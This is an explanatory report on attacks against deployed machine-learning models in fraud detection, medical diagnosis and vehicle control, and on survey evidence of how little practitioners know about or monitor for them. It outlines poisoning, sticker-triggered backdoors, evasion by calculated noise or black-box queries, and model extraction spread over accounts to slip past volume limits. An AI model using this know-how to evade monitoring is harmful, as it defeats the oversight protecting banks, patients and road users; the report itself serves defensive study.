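# Why organisations miss attacks on machine-learning systems in fraud detection, diagnosis and vehicle control

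## How can a machine-learning system be attacked, and why can ordinary monitoring miss it?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use models to detect fraudulent payments, hospitals use them to look for disease in scans, and vehicle makers use them to recognise what is on the road ahead. An attack on a model is a deliberate attempt to make it produce errors, to extract information about the data it learned from, or to copy it. This definition excludes attacks that use AI as a tool, such as phishing emails written with a chatbot. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models and defences against them.

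Security staff watch an organisation's computers for intruders, and engineers watch its models for faults. Both can miss an attack on a model, because the attacker often doesn't need to break into any computer, and the model can still give right answers in nearly every case the attacker isn't targeting.

### What a model does

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) writes it as f(X, ω), where X stands for the inputs and ω for the parameters. During training, a computer adjusts ω until f(X, ω) matches the known correct answers, Y, called labels, as closely as possible. The fitted function is also meant to come close on new inputs, X_t, that were not used in training, so that f(X_t, ω) ≈ Y_t. Testing can provide evidence that it does, but training does not guarantee it for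 every input.

The input to a fraud system describes one payment: its amount, merchant, time, place and device, and the card's recent history. The output is a score, say between 0 and 1, for how much the payment resembles past fraud. The bank blocks payments that score above a threshold it chooses, or holds them for an analyst. The labels come from earlier payments that customers disputed or investigators examined. They arrive late, and practitioners call the time between a decision and its label "label delay".

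A diagnostic model takes in a scan, stored as a grid of brightness values, and returns the probability that it shows a particular finding, such as a tumour or a collapsed lung. It is trained on older scans that doctors have labelled. Depending on the product, the model may mark the image or reorder the radiologist's queue for the day. A doctor usually still looks at the scan, but perhaps later or with the model's answer already in mind.

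A driving system takes in a stream of camera images and, in some vehicles, radar or laser measurements. Many times a second, its models locate the objects in view and classify each one, for example as a pedestrian, lorry or stop sign. Other software uses that description to decide on steering and braking. Nobody reviews the individual outputs as they appear, and a wrong one may matter within a second or two.

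### Attacks from data collection to daily use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on models, numbered AI 100-2. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, divides a model's life into a training stage, when its parameters are learned, and a deployment stage, when it handles new inputs. It also separates predictive systems, which include all three described above, from generative ones such as chatbots, which face further attacks of their own.

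The earliest attack on this timeline is poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or its labels so that the resulting model makes mistakes. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, gives the example of a model that sets doses of the anticoagulant drug warfarin from patients' details. Researchers added malicious records at a poisoning rate of 8%, and the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. An attacker may not need access to the organisation's own databases, because some organisations keep retraining their models on outside data, and anyone who can supply that data can try to poison it.

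Poisoning is much easier to notice when the damage is widespread. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance "availability poisoning", and observe that standard performance measures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for a small number of chosen cases, so average accuracy barely changes and is a poor way to detect it.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern is present. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an example in which researchers trained a classifier of US street signs to recognise stop signs correctly unless they carried a particular sticker, in which case it labelled them "speed limit". The attacker has to plant the association during training and present the sticker later. In between, the owner can test the model on any number of clean images and find nothing wrong. Vassilev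 and colleagues also report a theoretical result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the deployed model unchanged and alters its input so that it gives a wrong output. In one example from the 2019 catalogue, researchers added noise to an X-ray image, which changed the model's prediction from normal to abnormal. The noise is calculated rather than random. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can work out how a small change in each pixel affects the output, then shift the pixels to push the output towards the wrong answer while keeping the total change small. One explanation that Vassilev and colleagues mention for why this works is that models rely partly on image features that humans do not perceive.

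Full knowledge of a model makes evasion easier, but an attacker doesn't need it. In a black-box attack, he sees only the model's answers to his own queries, so he repeatedly makes small changes to the input and keeps those that help. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to a NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues. Attackers don't always use mathematical methods, either. The report describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. In payment fraud, the attacker can change only what he controls, perhaps the amount, the merchant or the timing, and the result must still be a valid payment.

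Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a model by sending it many queries and training on the answers. The copy only needs to give similar answers to the original, not have the same parameters. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on BigML, an online machine-learning service, in which researchers used 1,150 queries to recover a model that sorted people into good and bad credit risks, in less than ten minutes. Extraction is often a step towards another attack. An attacker with a good copy can develop an evasion attack on it in private, so the victim's logs will contain none of the failed attempts and perhaps only the one that worked.

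In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a given record was in its training data. The simplest method is to check the model's error on that record. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the training examples, so its error tends to be lower on those examples than on others, and an unusually low error suggests that the record was among them. If researchers trained a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who could establish that a neighbour's record was in the data would learn the neighbour's diagnosis.

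### What the logs and dashboards record

Security teams commonly rely on security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers logs from many systems so that analysts can search them and raise alarms. TechTarget, a technology publisher, gives a typical example of what would raise an alarm: a user account with 130 failed logins in five minutes, most likely because someone is guessing passwords. Such an alarm depends on an event that would be unusual for an honest user.

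The events sent to a SIEM, the system that collects an organisation's security logs, do not ordinarily include a model's decisions. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance from a group of national cyber security agencies, lists the logs that an organisation should send first. They come from fourteen groups of sources, including laptops, firewalls, cloud platforms, databases and mobile phones, and record events such as logins, changes of permission, newly started programs and network connections. Some entries, such as the logs of calls to cloud services, could show that someone had used a model, but no group is devoted to what the model received or what score it returned. The agencies describe the list as a starting point to adapt, so an organisation can add these records, but it would have to think of doing so. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper from Microsoft, Siva Kumar,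 Nyström and colleagues called machine-learning environments "illegible" to security analysts because this kind of information was missing.

Engineers use a performance dashboard to see how many requests a model handles, how fast it answers and how often it crashes. The dashboard may also plot the distribution of inputs and scores from week to week, and it can show accuracy once labels are available. This is performance monitoring, which means tracking a deployed model's accuracy, speed and inputs to catch ordinary faults. One such fault is drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to correct answers. For example, when shoppers move online, last year's data may no longer reflect what a normal payment looks like. Attack monitoring is the separate activity of collecting and examining evidence that someone is deliberately manipulating a deployed model.

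Official documents separate security monitoring from performance monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system monitoring* (2025) cover security-relevant logs and expressly exclude logs about application performance. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses six categories, which Spoiled Lunch's *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. This is a sensible enough way to divide the work, but a model's scores will probably count as performance data and stay with the engineers, while the people trained to suspect an attacker work from other records.

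A fraudster with a genuine account may find out what sort of payment gets a low score. He then logs in with the right password and submits a request with every field filled in correctly. The SIEM records a successful login and a permitted connection. The dashboard counts one more request, answered at normal speed, with a low score like most of the others that day. Both tools have worked as intended. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign never touches a computer, so there is not even a login to record.

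Siva Kumar and colleagues listed eleven kinds of deliberate attack on machine-learning systems and asked whether each violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. They judged that seven do not, including evasion, poisoning, model stealing and membership inference. The attacker sends in a corrupted image, they write, "just like a legitimate user sends in a legitimate image". Backdoors are among the four that do violate it, because in their scenario the party that trains the model abuses the customer's trust.

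A SIEM can still help detect some attacks on models. An attacker who wants to alter scans inside a hospital may first have to break into its network, and that intrusion can leave the usual traces. Extracting a model takes many queries, so a simple limit on volume might expose a careless attacker. But 1,150 queries in ten minutes is about two a second, which might not stand out on a busy service, and a patient attacker could spread them over several accounts and days. Each query also succeeds, unlike a failed login, so any evidence lies in how the queries relate to one another. Some detection methods look for these relationships.

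### Attack or accident

Machine-learning systems can also fail without an attacker. Grosse and colleagues distinguish security failures, which an attacker causes, from safety failures, which nobody intends. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues call these intentional and unintentional failures, and some of the unintentional failures they list closely resemble attacks. Fog or a change in brightness can make an image classifier err much as deliberate noise does, and some unaltered images happen to fool a model. A stop sign may be missing from a junction because the wind knocked it down, which their catalogue, following other researchers, treats as more realistic than an attacker who alters the sign.

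An attack and an accidental failure can look the same in the logs. Suppose a vehicle records a time, an image and the output "speed limit" where there should have been "stop". A malicious sticker, a harmless sticker, low sun or a gap in the training data could have caused the error. The log contains the input and output, but whether this is a security or a safety failure depends on someone's intention, which no sensor measures. In fraud detection, many of the people behind the inputs are trying to deceive the bank anyway, so it is also hard to say where ordinary deception ends and an attack on the model begins.

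In an information sheet on data security for AI, the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies treat poisoned data and drift as separate risks (NSA, 2025). CPO Magazine reports their advice that drift causes a gradual loss of accuracy, while poisoning causes sharp spikes in problems. This rule of thumb is a reasonable first guess, but it can fail in both directions. Accuracy may fall overnight because a hospital has replaced its scanner, and targeted poisoning may produce no spike at all. Attackers can also exploit retraining, the remedy for drift. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors in industrial plants that operators retrain regularly because the plant's normal readings change over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train such a detector to accept them, so that a later, real attack goes undetected.

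### Twenty payments in a million

An attack can have little effect on a model's measured performance, even when the bank knows which payments are fraudulent. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its model catches 800. An attacker learns to disguise 20 of the payments that the model would otherwise have caught, while total fraud stays at 1,000. The catch rate, or recall, is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. Overall accuracy is the share of all payments that it classifies correctly. For simplicity, the table assumes that the model never flags an honest payment.

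| | Ordinary day | Day with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments caught | 800 | 780 |
| Fraudulent payments missed | 200 | 220 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 78% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.980% | 99.978% |

Accuracy falls by 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002 percentage points. False alarms would lower accuracy on both days, but the fall would be the same if their number did not change. A dashboard that rounds to two decimal places shows 99.98% on both days. The fall is so small because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1 and therefore largely determine the average. A model that approved every payment would catch no fraud and still be 99.9% accurate.

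The catch rate is the better measure, but an engineer may not notice a two-point fall over a single day. If the model catches each of the day's 1,000 fraudulent payments with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest, the number caught will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 13 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2). Even without an attack, it would catch 780 or fewer on about 6% of days, or roughly once every two and a half weeks. Staff would soon start to ignore an alarm set to go off at 78%.

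If the attacker keeps going for thirty days, the shortfall reaches 600 payments, against a chance variation of about 70. That is large enough to stand out clearly, provided that the labels have arrived by then and nothing else has changed the catch rate. The bank would then have good evidence that its model catches less fraud than it used to. But to find out whether someone had been probing the model, an analyst would need the bank to have kept records of the individual payments, including any trial runs before the first success.

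## What do surveys show practitioners know about attacks on models?

A bank will keep the records that could expose an attack on its fraud model only if somebody there thinks an attack is possible. In four studies published between 2020 and 2022, researchers asked the people who build and protect machine-learning systems what they knew about such attacks. They collected the answers before chatbots spread through offices, and awareness may well have changed since. Some newer surveys have far more respondents, but their questions are less specific, usually about whether a business has any security practices for any kind of AI.

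### Twenty-eight organisations in 2020

The best-known figure comes from Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, the Microsoft team that called machine-learning environments illegible to security analysts. They interviewed 28 organisations, mostly in the United States and Europe, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though in some organisations one person did both jobs. The sample excluded start-ups and leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. Every organisation already knew the Security Development Lifecycle, a widely used routine for finding flaws in ordinary software before release. These organisations were probably better prepared than the average company of the time.

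The researchers write in their introduction that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Their findings section gives 22 of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The researchers may have counted those three as a "no" in the introduction. The percentage hardly changes, from 89% to 88%, though only 79% of the full sample said they lacked the tools. The wording is a bigger problem, because the table of results gives the question as whether the organisation secures its machine-learning systems today, and a company could be doing something to secure a model and still lack the right tools.

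Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. All 28 called the security of their AI systems important to the business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who worried more about targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts also assumed that popular toolkits for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, had already been tested against these attacks. The researchers suggest that analysts were used to ordinary software, which they could expect a large company to have tested before release. Some organisations that rented models from an online service expected the provider to have dealt with the problem.

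The researchers then went through a list of eleven attacks and asked each organisation to choose the one that would affect it most.

| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Evasion with digital inputs | 2 |
| Evasion with physical objects | 0 |
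| Four other attacks | 0 |

These choices add up to 29, although 28 organisations made one choice each. The paper's count of organisations by sector also adds up to 29, so any single entry could be off by one. The top of the ranking is probably still correct. The researchers suggest that poisoning worried people because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abusive messages in 2016 after users sent it similar ones.

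No organisation chose physical attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign. The researchers attribute this to their sample, in which no organisation had physical products like cars or drones. The result is therefore not evidence that vehicle makers were unconcerned.

### How many people had heard of the attacks

An organisation can have one expert and many developers who have never heard of attacks on models. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed individuals rather than organisations, using an online questionnaire that ran from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 finished, and 83 practitioners remained after the researchers removed students. But Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, give the number as 72.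 The original study also had a separate pilot with 41 people at AI-related companies and 32 students, which may have contributed to the discrepancy.

The questionnaire named four attacks: poisoning, evasion, model inversion and impersonation, in which an attacker passes for somebody else. It briefly explained each one so that people who knew an attack by another name could recognise it. Even so, 24% of the practitioners had heard of none of the four. For each attack, more than half had at least heard of it.

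Boenisch and colleagues describe another result inconsistently. In the results section, they write that 10–20% of respondents had "implemented an attack", for example to test a defence. But their description of the questionnaire and the caption to the relevant chart refer to people who had put in place measures against the attack. Attacking a model and defending one are different skills, so this figure is best not relied on.

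They also combined the answers into an awareness score, on which the median respondent scored 0.39. The least aware person in the sample scored 0 and the most aware scored 1, so the median mainly describes how the 83 people were spread between the two. It doesn't mean that the median respondent knew 39% of what a practitioner ought to know. The score also covers knowledge of defences and privacy methods, including some that are not specific to machine learning. The 24% is therefore much better evidence of low awareness.

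The score is more useful for comparing people within the sample. It rose with the number of years someone had worked with machine learning, with a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Respondents who developed their own models or tools scored higher than those who only applied existing ones. Neither academic degrees nor company size made a detectable difference. People who worked with data directly about individuals did not score significantly higher than others, which is a little discouraging for hospitals. Although 65% of respondents called the security of their models important or very important, these respondents knew no more about it than the rest.

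Observing a model's inputs after deployment was among the methods respondents had used most often. Like access control and data cleaning, it was a familiar technique that up to half of them had used. The questionnaire did not establish what they were looking for, so an engineer who watches inputs for drift could have ticked the same box as one who watches for an attacker.

In 2022, Grosse and colleagues published a survey with a larger sample of 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries. They recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, and asked them to rate their own knowledge. Of the respondents, 82% said they were knowledgeable about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about adversarial machine learning. Only 17.3% said they were knowledgeable about all three.

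About three-quarters of the practitioners in the 2021 study had heard of at least one attack, under a third in the 2022 study called themselves knowledgeable, and 18% of the organisations in the 2020 study claimed a working knowledge. These figures are reasonably consistent, given that the questions concerned different levels of knowledge. They do not show a trend, because the samples and questions differed between studies.

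All three figures may be too high. Boenisch and colleagues told people at the start that the questionnaire was about security and privacy, which they acknowledge may have attracted those already interested. The average would also have been lower if nine more people whom Grosse and colleagues approached had taken part. They looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they didn't know enough, hadn't met the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field.

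Reports of concern also need to be read with some caution. Grosse and colleagues' survey included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

### Confusing an attack on a model with a break-in

A practitioner may recognise the name of an attack and still misunderstand how it works. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European organisations with fewer than 200 employees about how they pictured these attacks. In interviews of about 40 minutes, each participant described a real project, drew the steps that data passed through, and considered where an attacker might interfere. The interviewers then described particular attacks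 and asked how they might apply. The researchers date the interviews to April–July 2019, but also write that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to work remotely, so 2020 or later seems more likely.

Five of the 15 practitioners interviewed never mentioned attacks on models until the interviewers did. Another five said they were not very concerned about them. Six felt unsure of themselves once the subject came up, including three of the five who had not raised it.

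Many participants confused attacks on models with ordinary computer intrusions. One took the word "backdoor" to mean malicious code hidden in a software module. Another began by discussing evasion but ended up discussing whether the attacker would have the right access keys. A third thought a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although the attacker could have uploaded the harmful data as a user. This confusion may be the study's most important finding for monitoring, because someone who imagines every attack as a break-in will expect login records and firewalls to reveal it. Those may show nothing unusual, as in the example of the fraudster with a genuine account.

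The confusion also makes it difficult to count defences. Thirteen participants described protective measures, and all thirteen included a conventional one such as encryption or passwords. Eight described something that would make an attack on the model harder, but they had often introduced it for other reasons. In several projects, people checked the model's output or the team retrained the model on difficult cases, simply to improve the results. These practices may well hinder an attacker, but they are unlikely to reveal that an attack is taking place.

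Seven of the 15 participants doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability, and four regarded the problem as somebody else's responsibility. All three participants from healthcare worked for the same company. One could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model, and another said, "we do not really protect the machine learning part." In contrast, a participant in cybersecurity described common criminals committing semi-automated fraud through gaps in AI systems and the processes around them. This person added that the criminals probably didn't know that what they were doing had a name.

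Bieringer and colleagues stopped recruiting at 15 people because later interviews were producing no new topics. This is a sensible way to find out which misunderstandings exist, but the sample is too small to show how common each one is. It also lacks large companies. The researchers approached two multinationals, and both refused to take part after an internal risk assessment.

### Twenty-four reported circumventions

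Grosse and colleagues asked their 139 participants whether they had encountered a circumvention of an AI-based workflow or system. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes. Judging by the participants' own descriptions, far fewer had seen an attack on a model.

| What the participant described | Replies | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on a model | 5 | 3.6% |
| A data breach or privacy problem | 6 | 4.3% |
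| Another security incident, such as theft of computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

Three of the five attacks were cases of evasion. In one, job applicants sent in many applications to work out what the system rewarded. In the other two, image recognition errors had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, and in both cases the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Without the vehicle cases, three attacks remain, or 2.2% of the sample.

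The remaining two replies described poisoning. One gave little detail beyond the fact that models had been retrained to give false outputs. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. They had permission to work with the data, so their activity would have looked normal in an access log.

None of the five descriptions mentions payments or patients. That is weak evidence that banks and hospitals were safe, because participants could report only what they had noticed and nine of the 24 replies were too vague to classify. The true number of attacks could be higher than five for either reason, or lower if other apparent attacks were also accidents.

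Asked how likely an attack on their AI systems was in the next 12 months, 49.6% of participants answered "low" or "very low" and 17.2% "high" or "very high". Attacks on models also came up less often than other concerns in answers to an open question about the most pressing security challenges, which came before any mention of particular attacks. The researchers could link 21 of the concerns to attacks on models, with only three naming evasion, compared with 35 to conventional security and 52 to data in a broad sense, such as leaks or the difficulty of sharing it safely.

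### Reasons for judging an attack irrelevant

Practitioners are sometimes unconcerned about an attack for reasons other than ignorance. Grosse and colleagues described each attack to participants in two sentences, without naming it, and asked how relevant it was to them and why. The table gives the three most frequent reasons for judging an attack irrelevant, with the number of replies. For membership inference, two reasons tied for a lower place, and several replies gave no reason.

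| Attack | Most frequent reasons |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | Outsiders cannot reach the data (14); does not apply to this use (9); no believable attacker (8) |
| Evasion | Outsiders cannot reach the data (11); does not apply to this use (10); no believable attacker (7) |
| Membership inference | Does not apply to this use (10); the data are not sensitive (9); outsiders cannot query the model, or no believable attacker (3 each) |
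| Model stealing | Does not apply to this use (13); outsiders cannot query the model (7); too hard to do (4) |

Some of these reasons are good. One participant's organisation trained its models on data from its own clinical studies, which makes poisoning by a stranger less likely. A company that publishes its training data has little to fear from membership inference. Other participants said they replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless.

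Dismissing evasion can be reasonable for a model that reads only internal files, because an attacker may have no way to alter its input. That reason is weak for a bank's fraud model, since every customer supplies inputs by making payments, and for a vehicle, since its maker does not control what people stick on road signs. Five of the replies that dismissed evasion also discussed the quality of the training data, which an evasion attack does not change. Six respondents who did think evasion relevant treated it as an ordinary fault, such as a model learning its training examples too closely.

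The 40 participants who claimed knowledge of adversarial machine learning were significantly more concerned about the real attacks than the other 99, and their organisations had more protective measures in place. This may be because training makes people more careful or, as the researchers point out, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about the subject. Participants who had encountered or expected a circumvention also reported more protective measures.

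The 18 participants in healthcare were no more concerned about membership inference than the other participants, despite the sensitivity of medical records. The researchers warn that their statistical test may have missed a real difference. The sample also leaned towards Europe and North America, and up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience. The researchers did not test whether participants knew as much as they said they did.

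### Newer surveys ask about AI in general

The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has commissioned two more recent surveys. For its *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), the research firm IFF telephoned 350 businesses that used AI or planned to, in January and February 2024. Of the 239 already using AI, 47% said they had no security practices specifically for AI, 40% said they had some, and 13% didn't know.

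Respondents' descriptions of these practices make the 40% less encouraging. IFF asked everyone who had such practices, or intended to, what they were. The most common answer, at 27%, was "firewalls for AI", followed by keeping personal data from third parties, at 19%. Other answers included passwords, insurance and staff training, and 29% could not say what the practices were, perhaps partly because some of those interviewed by phone were office managers or others outside IT. Nothing on the published list clearly refers to examining a model's inputs or outputs for signs of manipulation.

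Among businesses with no such practices and no plans for them, 14% had not considered the matter or didn't know enough about it, and another 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive. When asked what security features they expected AI companies to build into their products, 39% of all 350 businesses named none and 33% were unsure. In the 2020 interviews, some organisations trusted their suppliers to have dealt with attacks already. But by 2024 many buyers apparently had no particular expectation, although these were mostly much smaller businesses.

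DSIT reports that only 3% of the businesses IFF called completed an interview. Many of the others did not because they had no interest in AI or never came to the phone. It also says the results were not weighted to correct for the over-representation of medium and large firms, so they describe the businesses that took part rather than British business as a whole.

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has a better sample in this respect. Between August and December 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 randomly chosen businesses and weighted the answers to represent UK businesses by size, sector and region. It found that 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% had practices or processes to manage the security risks, or about 7% of all businesses. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, adds that a third had no plans to introduce any.

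The 40% covers businesses already using AI, while the 24% includes some that were only considering it, so the two figures don't show a decline over two years. Business size also matters. In the 2024 survey, only 31% of firms with fewer than ten employees had practices specific to AI, against 40% overall, and such firms make up 81% of UK employers, according to DSIT.

Both surveys also leave unclear what kind of AI a business had in mind. In 2024 the interviewers asked separately about machine learning, computer vision and language processing, so predictive models were within scope. But users named ChatGPT most often, at 38%, and DSIT does not break down the security answers by type of AI. The 2025/2026 figure refers only to "AI technology". A firm that tells its staff not to paste client details into a chatbot could truthfully answer yes to either question, even if it also ran a fraud model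 that nobody monitored.

Kakkad and colleagues asked about predictive models by name, including regression, decision trees and neural networks. Their online survey had only 12 participants, recruited through a university's alumni and at a conference in March 2023, so the answers are probably much older than the paper's 2026 date. Five of the 12 had encountered a security vulnerability in a machine-learning project. These vulnerabilities ranged from poor data privacy to encryption in small devices that could be reverse-engineered, so the result does not show that five participants had seen attacks on models.

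The paper's main statistical finding is that people with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on models. But according to the appendix, the question that was supposed to measure concern was whether participants agreed that machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem". Someone could agree with that without ever having thought about attacks, so unless the appendix contains a mistake, the finding is about enthusiasm for machine learning.

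Kakkad and colleagues also studied 15 students with an interest in security, nearly all of whom had practised on "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles in which players break into a deliberately weak system. Nine had learned about attacks on websites this way and nine about cryptography, but only one about adversarial machine learning. When given a new exercise that involved poisoning a chatbot's training data, none solved it in the 15 minutes allowed. The exercise was hard and the group was small, but the results suggest that people entering the security profession were not learning about adversarial machine learning from their usual training material.

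Some surveys on AI and security cover attackers who use AI as a tool, rather than attacks on models. Grosse and colleagues cite a 2021 study, *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* by Mirsky and colleagues, in which 22 organisations judged 24 of 33 offensive AI techniques to be a significant threat. A company can be very worried about convincing fake emails and know nothing about evasion, so high concern in a poll about "AI threats" is not evidence that anyone is monitoring a model for attacks.

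### Banks, hospitals and vehicle makers in the samples

Few of the people in these studies worked in fraud detection, diagnosis or vehicle control. The table covers the four studies that describe participants' sectors in enough detail to count those who did.

| Study | Finance | Healthcare | Vehicle makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020 | 2 banks | 5 organisations | None |
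| Bieringer and colleagues, 2022 | None | 3 people at one company | None |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | About 7 people, including insurance | 18 people | Not reported |
| DSIT, 2024 | 50 businesses, including insurance | 50 businesses, including social care | Not separated from other manufacturers |

The 2020 interviews covered too few organisations in each sector to support a percentage for any one sector. Even if all five healthcare organisations had been picked at random and had said they did not secure their models, the true share of healthcare organisations that do could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). For two banks, the limit would be 78%. The researchers did not pick organisations at random, and they do not give the answers by sector.

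Of the 50 financial businesses DSIT surveyed, 27 had fewer than ten employees and only four had 250 or more, so the group can't represent the large banks that handle most card payments. The 2025/2026 survey excludes public-sector organisations other than schools, colleges and universities, which rules out hospitals run by the National Health Service. There is almost nothing on vehicle makers apart from the two doubtful incidents reported to Grosse and colleagues.

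The results also depend on who answered. DSIT's interviewers asked for the person responsible for cyber security, who may not know what the engineers record about a model. Boenisch and colleagues questioned practitioners who work with models, and several of them said that the IT department took care of security. Some, in businesses of every size, reported that nobody was responsible for securing the models. Only the 2020 study set out to hear from both security staff and people who work with models at each organisation. One would need to ask both groups at a large bank to learn whether anybody examines its fraud model for attacks.

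Even so, the older studies agree that a large share of participants knew little about attacks on models, and that some who knew the terms confused these attacks with ordinary intrusions. The studies' flaws probably don't explain this away, because the samples mostly favoured interested or well-prepared people. I would expect a similar mixture among the staff of banks, hospitals and vehicle makers in those years.

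## How many deployed models are monitored, and for what?

An engineer who has never heard of evasion may still notice its effects if someone is monitoring the model. Two surveys asked practitioners about monitoring of any kind, not specifically for attacks. In one, respondents estimated on average that models were monitored in fewer than 40% of deployed projects. In the other, 77% of respondents said they monitored their models. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of projects and the second is a share of respondents.

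### Counting projects and counting people

The lower figure comes from an international survey that ran from January to April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) and *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) report the results. Of 276 people who responded, 188 from 25 countries completed the questionnaire. The researchers recruited them through partner companies and social media, and most came from Europe and South America. Banking and healthcare were among the most common sectors, but neither paper gives separate monitoring figures for them.

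In the questionnaire, 160 people estimated from experience what percentage of projects that reach production have their models monitored. The mean answer was 38.7%, and the table shows the distribution.

| Deployed projects with monitored models | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 33% |
| 20–40% | 21% |
| 40–60% | 19% |
| 60–80% | 8% |
| 80–100% | 19% |

Kalinowski and colleagues conclude that less than 40% of models in production are monitored, but the figure is an average of respondents' personal estimates. If one respondent has deployed a single project and monitors it, and another has deployed nine and monitors none, their answers of 100% and 0% average 50%, although only one project in ten is monitored.

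The figure is also less precise than the paper suggests. Its 95% confidence interval of 38.5% to 38.8% is implausibly narrow for 160 people. The researchers used bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result varies by repeatedly drawing random samples from the real answers. The printed intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 32, which is the square root of 1,000, the number of samples drawn. They apparently describe the average of all the samples instead of the variation between them. Correcting this gives a range of roughly 33% to 44%, which doesn't account for who chose to take part.

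The 77% comes from *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Of all participants, 47% used automated monitoring, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined these methods. Counting reliance on user feedback as monitoring is fairly generous, and without that group the total falls to 68%.

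Somebody who has deployed five models and monitors one can truthfully claim to monitor, so a high share of people can report monitoring even when a low share of models is monitored. The 2022 answers support this explanation. Two-thirds of respondents said at least 20% of models were monitored, so at least two-thirds had come across some monitoring, which is not far from the other survey's 77%. The two surveys are therefore poor evidence that monitoring became more common between them.

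Their samples also differ. In the 2025 survey, 35% of participants lived in Pakistan, 23% in Australia and 20% in the United States. These shares total 78%, but the paper's limitations section gives 85%. Two-thirds of participants worked in teams of ten people or fewer, and just over half had at most three years' experience with machine learning. The researchers recruited 63 participants mainly through LinkedIn and the other 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey was anonymous, so they could not confirm where anybody worked. Education was the most common field, at 27%, and 12% had experience in healthcare. The 77% is therefore an unreliable guide to large banks or vehicle makers.

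*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, reviews 94 sources, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. It does not update either percentage, because it counts what researchers and vendors write about, which may differ a good deal from what organisations do.

### What engineers look for

In the 2022 survey, 63% of those who answered said their projects monitored inputs and outputs, and 62% chose "outputs and decisions". Fewer said they monitored explanations of the model's answers (28%) or fairness (13%). The list had no option for attacks, but respondents could write in other answers. Kalinowski and colleagues give drift and records of processor and memory use as examples of these. Like the 2021 questionnaire, the survey did not establish whether anyone examined the inputs and outputs for signs of an attacker.

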